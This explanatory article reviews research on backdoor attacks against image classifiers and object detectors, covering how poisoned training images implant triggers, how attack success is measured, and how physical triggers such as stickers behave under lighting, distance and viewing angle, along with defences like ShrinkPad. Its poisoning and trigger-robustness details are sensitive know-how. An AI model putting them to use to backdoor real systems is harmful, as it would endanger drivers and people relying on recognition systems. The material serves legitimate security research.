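# Reliability of Backdoor Triggers under Real Lighting, Viewing Angle and Distance

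## Backdoors, triggers and the path from object to pixels

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or object the attacker chooses. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. In computer vision, researchers have used coloured squares, sunglasses and printed T-shirts as triggers.

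Most published success rates come from stamped triggers, which software writes into the image file. A photographed trigger is a real object, and the light, the lens, the sensor and several stages of processing can each change how it looks before the image reaches the model. A backdoor that works on image files may therefore fail in front of a camera. Anyone judging the risk to driver assistance, face recognition at a door or video surveillance needs to know how often that happens.

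### How poisoned images create a backdoor

The standard example is a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from 8,612 images of American road signs, each with a label (stop, speed limit or warning) and a box marking the sign's position. They copied stop-sign images, drew a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They used the boxes to place the square and scale it to the sign, but the data didn't record the angle between sign and camera, so the square never tilted with the sign. They then trained a network on the clean images together with the altered copies, which researchers call poisoned images.

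Ordinary training on the poisoned dataset installs the backdoor. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) divides the loss on a dataset with poisoned images into a clean loss and an attack loss. The image of a poisoned stop sign differs from the original only by the yellow square, so a network that ignored the square would get one of the two wrong. Both losses become small only if the network learns to classify the bare sign as "stop" and the sign with the square as "speed limit". Gu and colleagues examined one of their sign networks and found three groups of neurons, in the last layer that extracts visual features, that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

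The attacker needs some influence over training, but it can be small. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays another firm to train a model or downloads a ready-made one. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who could only add images to the training data. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to give a face recognition model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

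Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. An adversarial pattern has to exploit weaknesses that the model already has. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues point out that attackers who corrupt the training can choose the sticker freely, because the model learns to respond to whichever one they pick.

Software stamps a trigger by mixing two images, pixel by pixel:

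x' = (1 − α)x + αt

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger image, and x' is the result. Each image is stored as numbers for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The blending weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the trigger shows. If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 50 in the trigger, an α of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, a faint tint. An α of 1 gives 50, so the trigger completely replaces the photograph at that pixel.

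In one of their attacks, Chen and colleagues used a single α for the whole picture, so a pale cartoon covered the entire face. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) lets α vary from pixel to pixel. This version also covers the patch on the road sign, where α is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. An opaque object in front of a camera resembles the patch because it hides what is behind it. A faint pattern over a whole scene is much harder to produce with physical objects.

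In the formula, t is a fixed block of pixel values, so every poisoned sign gets the same yellow patch with the same crisp edges, whether the photo was taken at noon or at dusk. A shadow across the sign does not darken the patch.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two main measures of a backdoored classifier as probabilities. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

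Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because a buyer will usually test a model on their own images, which contain no trigger. In the stop-sign experiment, clean accuracy averaged 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square backdoor, which classified 90.3% of the stamped stop signs as speed limits. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A buyer might have noticed these drops by checking each class separately.

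Even a classifier with no backdoor can have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, because some test images already belong to the target class. If there are ten equally common classes, about 10% of the images belong to the target class, and a simple count records them as successes when an accurate classifier labels them correctly. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers, made each one the target in turn and averaged the results. Without a trigger, the "success rate" was about 10%, from models that classified 99 to 100% of clean images correctly. An ASR of 12% in such a test would therefore mean that the attack had almost no effect. This baseline falls as the number of classes grows (it is below 0.1% with the 1,283 people in the test data of Chen and colleagues), and it nearly vanishes if the tester leaves out images that already belong to the target class.

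A trigger can also cause errors just by covering part of an object. One version of the road-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success. A network without a backdoor labelled 90.0% of clean signs correctly but only 82.0% of signs with the yellow square, so the attack would have scored 18% against it. The attack scored over 98% against the backdoored network, so the backdoor clearly had an effect, but this might be less clear with a weaker attack or a larger sticker.

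An attacker may want a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and names them, to draw no box at all. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) filmed volunteers in T-shirts and poisoned the training data by drawing a box around every person except the one in a blue shirt with a cartoon bear. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of video frames in which the wearer evades the detector. A frame counts as an evasion if the intersection over union (IoU) is below 0.5, where IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Shifting a box of the right size sideways by more than a third of its width brings the IoU below 0.5, so a frame can count as a success even though the detector reacted to the person.

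Other papers define a successful attack differently. *BadDet* (2022) also counts a box as vanished when the detector's confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) puts the trigger on one object at a time and tests whether the detector still finds that object's original class at an IoU of 0.5. It also shows that ASR can mislead when the attacker wants an object misclassified rather than missed, because a detector can assign two classes to one object. In one of its tests of the older *BadDet* attack, the detector reported the attacker's class on 99% of objects and also reported the correct class on 45% of them.

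Detectors without a backdoor also miss people, especially far away or in poor light, so a disappearance rate needs a baseline from the same scene. Ma and colleagues provide one for a single 11-second clip, in which three people walk away from the camera, hiding the bear. The detectors find all three.

### From object to model input

Gu and colleagues also tried their trigger outdoors. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it and gave the picture to the network they had trained on stamped squares. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. In the journal version, they call this the first real-world demonstration of the attack. The single published photograph of one note on one sign shows that the attack can work on a physical object, but not how often it does. Gu, Liu and colleagues do write in their introduction that a Post-it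 note makes networks misclassify stop signs more than 90% of the time, but they measured that rate using stamped squares.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) names several factors that a physical trigger must withstand: illumination, printing and material, occlusion, distance, viewing angle and position in the frame. These factors affect the trigger at different points between the object and the model, and the Post-it note can illustrate them in order.

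1. Surface or print. The note has a colour and a finish, and it can curl, fade or get dirty. A T-shirt also folds. If the trigger is a printout of a digital pattern, the printer adds errors of its own: *BadCLIP++ (2026)* mentions inconsistent colour saturation, blurred and jagged edges and slight differences in size.

2. Light. A camera records the light that the note reflects, which depends on the lamp or sky as much as on the paper. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a simple model of reflection with three terms: a constant for light from all around, a term that varies with the angle between the surface and the light source, and a highlight that depends on where the viewer stands. The same yellow can turn out bright, dull, orange under a street lamp or white with glare, and a shadow may cross half of it.

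3. Geometry. In an idealised pinhole camera, a point at distance X to the side and Z ahead lands on the sensor at u = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. At twice the distance the note is half as wide. From an angle the square narrows and its sides stop being parallel. Its place in the frame changes whenever the camera moves, and a branch or a passer-by can hide part of it.

4. Lens and exposure. A longer focal length narrows the field of view and spreads the note over more of the sensor. Poor focus blurs it, and so does movement while the sensor is collecting light. The camera adjusts the exposure time to the brightness of the scene, as *Deep Camera (2019)* explains, so a bright sky behind the sign can leave the note dark.

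5. Sensor and compression. The sensor adds noise, and a typical colour sensor measures only one colour at each pixel. An image signal processor, the part of the camera that turns raw readings into a picture, fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), removes noise, converts colours, adjusts tones and compresses the file. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision (2017)* describes this sequence and adds that modern processors can have hundreds of proprietary stages, so two phones need not record the same yellow. White balance, which removes the tint of the light source, can shift the colour if the camera misjudges the source. Some of the changes are reversible and others destroy detail. In the set-up of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines (2026)* tone and colour adjustments are invertible, noise removal and demosaicing cause most of the distortion,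 and JPEG compression adds further losses.

6. Cropping and resizing. Many vision models take images of one fixed size. Wenger and colleagues used a phone with a 12-megapixel camera, but their images measure 224 by 224 pixels. Ma and colleagues filmed in 1080p, and two of their detectors take 416 by 416. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, so fine parts of a trigger can disappear. A crop can cut off an edge of the trigger or move it within the frame.

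A stamped trigger is typically added after the fifth step, so unlike the rest of the photograph, it has not been through the camera. In 2017, Chen and colleagues imitated the variation between cameras in an attack where the trigger was a single photograph of a face. They changed each pixel value at random by at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. This resembles a little sensor noise but does not account for lighting, distance or angle.

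### Identical triggers in training and in use

Research on backdoor attacks and defences after 2017 dealt mostly with digital triggers, which are added to image files. Wenger and colleagues noted this in 2020 and pointed out that such attacks assume someone who can alter images inside the victim's processing pipeline while it runs. Anyone who can do that has already broken into the system. A photographed trigger, such as a sticker, needs no break-in, so it is the more realistic threat if it works.

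Li and colleagues then observed that most existing experiments used a static trigger, with the same appearance and position in every training and test image. A high ASR under those conditions shows that the network has learned one particular arrangement of pixels, but not how much variation it tolerates, and a camera varies the arrangement in every frame. When Li and colleagues moved the trigger slightly in the test images, success dropped sharply.

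Researchers have been slow to change how they test backdoors in object detectors. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the two earlier backdoor studies on detectors had not measured attack success on video of real scenes. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues found that researchers had still tested existing attacks on detectors with the trigger in a single fixed position, such as the top left corner or the centre of the object.

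## How much a trigger can change before the model ignores it

A model trained on a static trigger can learn a broad rule or a narrow one. Suppose every poisoned image has the same small square in its bottom right corner and the label "deer". The model could learn to predict "deer" wherever the square appears in the picture, or only when it appears in that corner in those exact shades, because both rules fit the training images.

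Training on ordinary photographs may favour the narrower rule. Fur, leaves and gravel contain small patches of dark and light pixels, and clean images of them have correct labels. A network that classified anything resembling the square as "deer" would get some of these images wrong during training. Taking the position into account as well would avoid most of those errors.

### How a network can learn a position

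Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid at each point. The weights are the same everywhere, so when an object moves, the responses move with it. Some networks, such as residual networks (ResNets), then average each filter's responses over the whole image. This step, called global pooling, should in theory discard the object's position. The older VGG networks instead end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each location and can respond differently to the same object in a corner and in the centre.

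*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that global pooling does not completely remove information about position, because filters can respond differently at the edges of the image. For example, if a filter three pixels wide is centred on each pixel of a row in turn, its right-hand weight always multiplies the pixel to the right of the centre, so it never reaches the leftmost pixel. If the other two weights are zero, the filter responds to a bright spot anywhere in the row except at that pixel.

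Kayhan and van Gemert placed identical patches at the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a very small network to tell the two cases apart. The network, which had one layer, a single five-by-five filter and global pooling, classified every image correctly. Edge effects reach further inwards in deeper networks. A ResNet with 18 layers could still tell the two positions apart with a border 128 pixels wide added on every side, whereas no pixel in a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels is more than 112 from the edge.

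A convolutional network can learn to respond to a trigger in only one place, but it doesn't have to. It is also hard to predict from the pixels alone which changes the network will tolerate. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) found that an altered trigger works if it produces activity inside the network similar to the original's, and that similar pixels do not guarantee similar activity.

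### Moving and recolouring a small patch

The experiments in which Li and colleagues found the sharp drop after moving a trigger used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, with some pixels black (value 0) and the others mid-grey (128). They trained two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, describes the training in more detail. A large share of the training images, one quarter, contained the trigger. The software also shifted each photograph at random by up to four pixels, a common way to make a classifier tolerate movement, but it did this before adding the patch, so the trigger was in the same position in every image that contained it.

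Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with the patch in its usual place. When they moved it two or three pixels in the test images, the ASR fell below 50%. The shift is less than a tenth of the image's width, but it is large relative to the patch, which is three pixels wide. Moving the patch sideways by two pixels leaves only a third of it overlapping its old position, and moving it by three leaves no overlap.

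They then kept the patch in place and replaced the grey with other values between 0 and 255. Darker values reduced the ASR sharply, while brighter ones made almost no difference. At the dark end this is unsurprising, because at 0 the patch is a plain black square and the pattern has gone. Li and colleagues leave the rest of the asymmetry unexplained, but a single filter shows how it could arise. Black pixels add nothing to the weighted sum, so when the filter lies exactly over the patch its response is

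r = vW + b

Here v is the value of the grey pixels, W is the sum of the weights over them, and b is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. In most such networks, a response counts only if it is positive. If W = 1 and b = −100, the original patch (v = 128) gives 28. A white patch (v = 255) gives 155, well above the threshold, and a darker one (v = 90) gives −10, which the network replaces with zero. Real networks have many filters and rescale the pixel values first, so this example is simplified.

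The same asymmetry appears with other triggers. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of attack, varying trigger strength (opacity, size or amount of distortion) separately in training and testing. Models trained on weak triggers usually responded to stronger ones too, but those trained on strong triggers often failed to respond to weaker ones.

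In one experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a white square. A network trained with the square at an opacity of 0.5 gave the attacker's answer on 92% of test images at an opacity of 0.3, 44% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.1, which is the baseline for ten classes. A network trained at 0.2 gave the attacker's answer on 94% of images at that opacity and 98% when the square was fully opaque. The decline at lower opacities can be later and more gradual. On CIFAR-10, a network that Lin and colleagues trained on an opaque trigger still gave the attacker's answer 92% of the time at an opacity of 0.7, compared with nearly 100% at full opacity.

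Changes to the whole photograph affected the ASR differently from changes to the patch alone. When Li and colleagues randomly varied the brightness of entire test images by up to 40%, the ASR of their opaque patch stayed at 100%. Changes to hue, contrast and saturation did not lower it either. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, also left the ASR at 100%, although it reduced the network's accuracy on clean images to 36%.

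This result doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of the darkened patch, because the tests differed in two ways. The whole-image tests used a black and white patch instead of a black and grey one, and white darkened by 40% has a value of 153, which is still brighter than the original grey. The surroundings also darkened in proportion, so the patch stood out from them about as much as before.

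A backdoor's fragility depends greatly on the kind of change. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested backdoored models with 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. On clean images, accuracy declined at a similar rate under most corruptions. On images with a trigger, the attack success rate barely changed under some corruptions and fell sharply under others. They used this difference to detect triggers. Their test increases the severity of each corruption until the model's prediction changes, then flags images for which the required severities vary widely.

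### Shrinking and padding as a defence

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know where the trigger is, but moving the whole image moves the trigger too. Li and colleagues use this in a defence they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks each incoming image by a few pixels, places it at a random position in a frame of the original size, and fills the remaining space with black.

Shrinking a 32-pixel image by four pixels produces a 28-pixel image, which can sit in the original frame in 5 × 5 = 25 positions. A patch from the bottom right corner returns to that corner in only one of them. The shrunken patch is also only about 2.6 pixels wide, so its black and grey pixels have partly merged with each other and with the background.

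Li and colleagues also tried mirroring the image from left to right. They tested both defences on three attacks. The first used an opaque patch, and the second used the same patch at an opacity of 0.2. The third, the label-consistent attack, poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. Its trigger was a different, symmetric pattern. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, excluding test images from the target class.

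| Attack | Network | No defence | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Opaque patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Faint patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 40.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Faint patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 67.1 | 3.7 | 95.7 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 98.8 |

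Mirroring an image moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, where the network has never seen it. This does nothing against the label-consistent attack, because its trigger is symmetric and mirroring leaves it unchanged. Shrinking the image makes the trigger smaller and, in most positions, also breaks the symmetry.

The ResNet was no more tolerant than the VGG network, and after a two-pixel shrink it lost more of its ASR in all three attacks. If global pooling discarded position, the ResNet should have been more tolerant. The result fits Kayhan and van Gemert's finding about image edges, but shrinking also changes the trigger's appearance, so position may not be the only cause.

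ShrinkPad needs no retraining or clean data, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. In the test with the opaque patch, shrinking by four pixels reduced that accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6% for VGG-19 and from 94.1% to 91.4% for ResNet-34. Mirroring reduced it by less than one percentage point. The protection also depends on the trigger having stayed the same during training. An attacker who applies similar random changes to the poisoned images during training can largely defeat it.

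To see what happens inside the networks when the trigger fails, Li and colleagues computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. When the trigger was in its usual place, these pixels lay mostly on the patch. After the image was shrunk and padded, they lay on the structure of the photographed object. The researchers also traced the most important internal channels for 100 test images. The network used nearly the same channels for an image with a displaced trigger as for the clean version, so it was classifying the object much as if the patch were absent.

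### A face recogniser with a square trigger

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found milder effects in a much larger model. They used a face recogniser for 2,622 people that other researchers had released with a backdoor already in it. Those researchers had started from a trained network, derived a square trigger from it by optimisation, and retrained the network on additional images containing that square. The backdoored network recognised about 75% of faces in clean photographs, three percentage points less than the original.

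The main test set had one photograph of each of the 2,622 people. Pasquini and Böhme blended the trigger square into every photograph at an opacity of 0.7 and saved the result as a JPEG. With the square unchanged, the model gave the target person's name for 89% of the photographs and the correct name for 10%. They then altered the square before blending it in, leaving the rest of the photograph alone. This isolates the effect of changing the trigger, whereas moving or refocusing a camera also changes the face.

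They increased each alteration step by step and plotted the ASR as a curve:

| Change to the trigger | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Falls steadily, about equally in both directions |
| Shearing (slanting the square) | Falls steadily, about equally in both directions |
| Resizing | Falls much faster when the square shrinks than when it grows |
| Shifting | Falls unevenly, with small peaks at multiples of eight pixels; rises at first towards the image centre |
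| Covering or removing parts | Falls at a rate that depends on the part |
| Brightness | Falls about equally for brighter and darker squares |
| Higher contrast or opacity | Rises |
| Sharpness | Almost no change |

When the trigger stopped working, the model nearly always returned the right name. The shares of correct names and target names added up to almost 100% at every setting, so a weakened trigger rarely made the model name a third person. This agrees with the saliency maps from CIFAR-10, where the network went back to classifying the object.

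The brightness result seems to differ from that of Li and colleagues, who could brighten their patch without harming the attack, but their change also increased contrast because they raised only the grey value in a black and grey patch. Pasquini and Böhme changed contrast and brightness separately and found that more contrast helped the attack, while more brightness did not. This suggests that contrast was what mattered on CIFAR-10 as well. Brightening a square with many shades also removes detail, because pixel values cannot exceed 255.

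Shrinking a trigger does more damage than enlarging it for at least two reasons. Halving a square's width leaves a quarter of its pixels, and resampling merges its finer details, whereas enlarging the square keeps those details at a larger scale. Pasquini and Böhme also kept the centre of the square fixed, so an enlarged trigger still covered its whole original area and hid more of the photograph, possibly including parts of the face. A smaller one uncovered areas that had been hidden in every poisoned image. Lin and colleagues also count a smaller patch as a weaker trigger, and the weaker triggers tended to fail in their tests.

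The occlusion curves compare the effect of removing the same number of pixels from different parts of the square. Removing the outer or bottom right part weakened the trigger about as much as removing pixels at random, but removing the inner or upper left part weakened it much more. Some areas of the pattern evidently contribute more to the response than others, which is plausible for a trigger produced by optimisation. For the upper left, Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the photograph underneath may also matter, because uncovering that area can expose some of the face and give the network more evidence of who the person is.

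The attack worked better on photographs where the square missed the face than on those where it touched the outline or also covered the mouth, although a covered mouth might be expected to help the attacker. The photographs without overlap tend to show small faces, and the original network without a backdoor recognised only 54% of them, against 97 to 98% in the other two groups, so the trigger had less competition from the face. On 1,000 photographs of strangers, whom the model could not recognise, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% with an unaltered trigger and generally declined more slowly as the trigger was changed.

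The peaks at multiples of eight pixels are harder to explain. Pasquini and Böhme thought JPEG compression might cause them, because it divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. But when they repeated the tests without the final compression, the attack success rate changed by less than two percentage points at every setting, including the shifts. This doesn't rule compression out, because the original photographs had already been compressed as JPEGs once.

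The network itself could produce the same spacing. The recogniser is a VGG network, which repeatedly halves the resolution by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block. After three halvings, one cell corresponds to eight pixels, so a shift of exactly eight pixels moves the internal pattern by one whole cell. A shift of three or five pixels falls between cells and can alter the pattern.

JPEG compression had little effect, lowering the attack success rate with an unaltered trigger by 0.7 percentage points. Pasquini and Böhme tested only one quality setting, 75, so stronger compression could have a larger effect.

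A repeat of the analysis used an age-estimation model that the same attack method had backdoored with a different square pattern. The ASR started lower, below 85%, and the curves were flatter. It did not matter much which part of the square was missing, and moving the trigger towards the centre no longer helped. The extra sensitivity of the upper left therefore seems specific to one trigger on one kind of photograph. The flatter curves are also weak evidence of robustness, because this model often gave the target answer even without the trigger.

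### Printed triggers in front of a webcam

To test whether the digital curves apply to real objects, Pasquini and Böhme printed the square trigger at different resolutions and mounted it on a rigid backing with a holder. Eight volunteers, sitting in different places under different lighting, held it next to their faces. A program first photographed each volunteer without the trigger and later stamped a digital copy of the trigger into that picture. It then displayed a red frame in the live webcam image, and took another picture once the volunteer had lined up the printed square with the frame.

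The frames reproduced five of the digital changes: rotation, resizing, and horizontal, vertical and diagonal shifts. This gave pairs of images of the same person with the trigger in the same place, one photographed and one stamped. Photographed and stamped triggers had similar success rates, but the model generally assigned a lower probability to its chosen answer when the trigger was photographed.

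The size of the gap varied from person to person. For one volunteer, confidence was already lower with the trigger in its normal position. For another, the two versions matched in that position and diverged only when the trigger was moderately displaced or altered. ASR can miss these drops in confidence because it counts an answer with 55% confidence the same as one with 99%. At lower confidence, a further disturbance such as blur would be more likely to change the answer.

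The red frame made the test easier for the attacker by guiding each volunteer to a known position, size and angle, which someone in front of an ordinary door camera would have to guess. The experiment therefore tests printing, lighting and the camera more than careless placement. The volunteers were also not people the model could already recognise, and the digital tests had shown that such people are easier for an attacker to use. Eight people are enough to show that results with a printed trigger can follow the digital curves, but too few to estimate how often the trigger would fail.

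### Why the two studies differ

Li and colleagues describe static triggers as vulnerable to slight changes. Pasquini and Böhme call their attack "somewhat robust" because they found no visually imperceptible change that brought the ASR below 50%. The two statements are partly compatible, because a small shift in pixels can still be visible. If a CIFAR-10 image were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for the face network, a shift of two or three pixels would become one of 14 to 21, which a person comparing the two versions would probably notice.

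Image size alone explains little once the distances are on the same scale, but trigger size may explain a lot. The CIFAR-10 patch covers nine of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists trigger sizes of 4%, 7% and 10% for the attack behind the face model. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, these are squares about 45, 59 and 71 pixels wide. A shift of 14 to 21 pixels moves such a square by a fifth to a half of its width, while the equivalent shift moves the CIFAR-10 patch by two-thirds of its width or more. Shrinking the image by an eighth also blurs a three-pixel-wide pattern beyond recognition, but a 59-pixel-wide pattern becomes 52 pixels wide and keeps most of its detail.

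Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored models and found that trigger size influenced the attack more than the share of poisoned images did. This is indirect evidence about changed triggers, because their main measurements used the same trigger in training and testing. The CIFAR-10 results do show that poisoning many images is not enough, since Li and colleagues put the trigger into a quarter of the training set and the response was still fragile.

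The type of network is a less likely explanation, because VGG-19 was one of the two fragile networks on CIFAR-10 and the more tolerant face recogniser is also from the VGG family.

Training method could matter, because the face trigger was derived from a network that had already learned to recognise faces at varying positions and sizes. A pattern that activates such a network may still do so when it moves a little. A CIFAR-10 result from Li and colleagues counts against this. For the trigger, they also tried a universal perturbation, which is a pattern computed from a clean network to disrupt its outputs on many different images. The ASR was 100% before any defence. Shrinking by four pixels reduced it to 12.4% for VGG-19 and 6.2% for ResNet-34, and mirroring reduced it to 3.6% and 0.7%.

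Optimising the trigger is therefore not enough to make it tolerate changes. But the perturbation, unlike the face trigger, was not a compact square, and the researchers trained the backdoored networks from scratch instead of retraining a finished one. Neither study varied trigger size and training method separately, so the results can't isolate the effect of either. The larger trigger seems the better explanation, mainly because it accounts for the results on both shifting and shrinking.

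## Distance and viewing angle

An attacker who stamps a trigger into an image file chooses its size in pixels, but a physical trigger appears smaller in a photo as it moves away from the camera and narrower as it turns to the side. Both changes can be calculated with geometry, so before running a test, a tester can estimate how many pixels of the trigger will reach the model.

### From centimetres to pixels

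Suppose a flat trigger of width W faces the camera at distance Z, with its left edge at X and its right edge at X + W. By the pinhole formula, u = fX/Z, the edges land at fX/Z and f(X + W)/Z, and the difference is the trigger's width in the image:

w = fW/Z

If the focal length f is in pixels, so is w. The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. For example, a 4 mm lens on a sensor with pixels 0.004 mm apart has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. With a frame 1,920 pixels wide, it covers about 88 degrees horizontally.

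For this camera, a 6 cm square at 1 m is 1,000 × 0.06 ÷ 1 = 60 pixels wide. It is 12 pixels wide at 5 m and 6 at 10 m. Doubling the focal length would double these widths but narrow the field of view.

Many detectors then shrink the frame. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) reduced their video from 1,920 pixels wide to 416 for the YOLO detectors. This multiplies every width by about 0.217, so the 6 cm square is about 13 pixels wide at 1 m, 2.6 at 5 m and 1.3 at 10 m.

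Now turn the square by an angle θ about its vertical centre line. Each edge is then (W/2) cos θ to the side of the centre. One edge is (W/2) sin θ nearer to the camera and the other is the same amount farther away. Projecting both edges gives

w = fWZ cos θ ÷ (Z² − (W²/4) sin² θ) ≈ (fW/Z) cos θ

The approximation works when the trigger is small compared with its distance. For the 6 cm square at 1 m, the error is below 0.1%. A flat trigger viewed from θ to the side therefore keeps about cos θ of its apparent width, an effect called foreshortening. That is 87% at 30 degrees, half at 60 and about a quarter at 75. The apparent height hardly changes, although at 1 m and 60 degrees the near edge looks about 5% taller than the far one. Tipping the square backwards reduces its apparent height instead.

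The table gives the width of the 6 cm square, in pixels, after the frame has shrunk to 416 pixels.

| Distance | Facing the camera | Turned by 30° | Turned by 60° | Turned by 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 13 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 m | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 m | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

### What shrinking removes

The area in pixels falls with the square of the distance. The shrunken square covers about 169 pixels at 1 m, 7 at 5 m and fewer than 2 at 10 m when it faces the camera.

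As distance increases, fine patterns disappear before plain colours do. If the square is a chessboard with eight fields along each side, each field is about 1.6 pixels wide at 1 m. At 5 m, each pixel spans about three fields in each direction and averages about nine black and white fields into grey, so the chessboard looks much like a plain grey card. A plain yellow square keeps its colour at greater distances, but at 10 m most of the pixels it touches also contain background, which dilutes the yellow.

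Detectors reduce the resolution again inside the network. A layer with a stride of 2 computes a response at every second pixel, which halves the width and height. After three such layers, neighbouring responses are 8 pixels apart. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of very small triggers to this downsampling. They trained the DETR detector with a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner of 640-pixel images, then resized the trigger in the test images. Shrinking it to 10 pixels, which corresponds to moving it five times as far away, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 87% to below 10%. Enlarging it to 100 pixels, which corresponds to halving the distance, also lowered the ASR, to about 70%.

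Tests with stamped triggers can leave out the smallest triggers. Dunnett and colleagues made the trigger 10% as wide as the object's shorter side, so it shrank with the object as a real sticker would. But they discarded triggers less than 4 pixels wide, so objects whose shorter side was under 40 pixels never had one. They also tested their detectors on other researchers' photographs of real road signs with triggers, but did not report those results separately by distance or angle.

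Distance affects face recognition differently, because the software usually finds the face, cuts it out and enlarges it to a fixed size. In the example camera, a face 15 cm wide covers 150 pixels at 1 m and 30 at 5 m. After the face is enlarged to 224 pixels, a 6 cm sticker on it is about 90 pixels wide in both cases. At 5 m, however, the camera recorded only 12 pixels across the sticker, and the software calculated the rest from them. Enlarging does not restore a fine stripe that the 12 pixels did not capture, so the sticker has its usual size but looks blurred.

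The face system still has an advantage over the detector because it crops the face from the full frame and starts with 12 pixels across the sticker instead of 2.6. Blur also makes the face harder to recognise. Wenger and colleagues found that, for some triggers, both the ASR and the model's accuracy fell as image quality declined.

### Printed patterns and a real basketball

The formulas give the number of pixels that arrive, but not how many a backdoor needs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this with physical triggers in *Detector Collapse*. Their backdoor has two versions that disable the whole detector, one by flooding its output with false boxes and the other by making it miss objects throughout the image. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on a standard collection of everyday photographs. By default, the stamped trigger was one eighth of the image's width and height.

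The physical test measured the attack's success rate over 100 consecutive frames in each of several regions around the trigger. The angle ranged from 15° to 165° and the distance from 1 to 5 m. Success peaked in the middle of the angle range, so 90° is presumably the head-on view. If so, a flat trigger would be turned 75° away from the camera at 15° and 165°.

Four of the triggers were fixed patterns: a Kitty cartoon, a chessboard, a picture of a basketball and a random pattern. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on varied images of basketballs and tested it with a real ball. The table gives success rates in per cent. The regions in the upper half of the table run across the range of angles, and those in the lower half, judging by the results, run from near to far.

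| What varied | Trigger | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | Kitty cartoon | 15 | 64 | 93 | 62 | 15 | 50 |
| Angle | Chessboard | 17 | 67 | 93 | 66 | 15 | 52 |
| Angle | Basketball picture | 15 | 55 | 95 | 60 | 14 | 48 |
| Angle | Random pattern | 5 | 18 | 88 | 17 | 6 | 27 |
| Angle | Real basketball | 58 | 85 | 92 | 86 | 60 | 76 |
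| Distance | Kitty cartoon | 52 | 84 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| Distance | Chessboard | 54 | 83 | 32 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Distance | Basketball picture | 54 | 90 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Distance | Random pattern | 61 | 72 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
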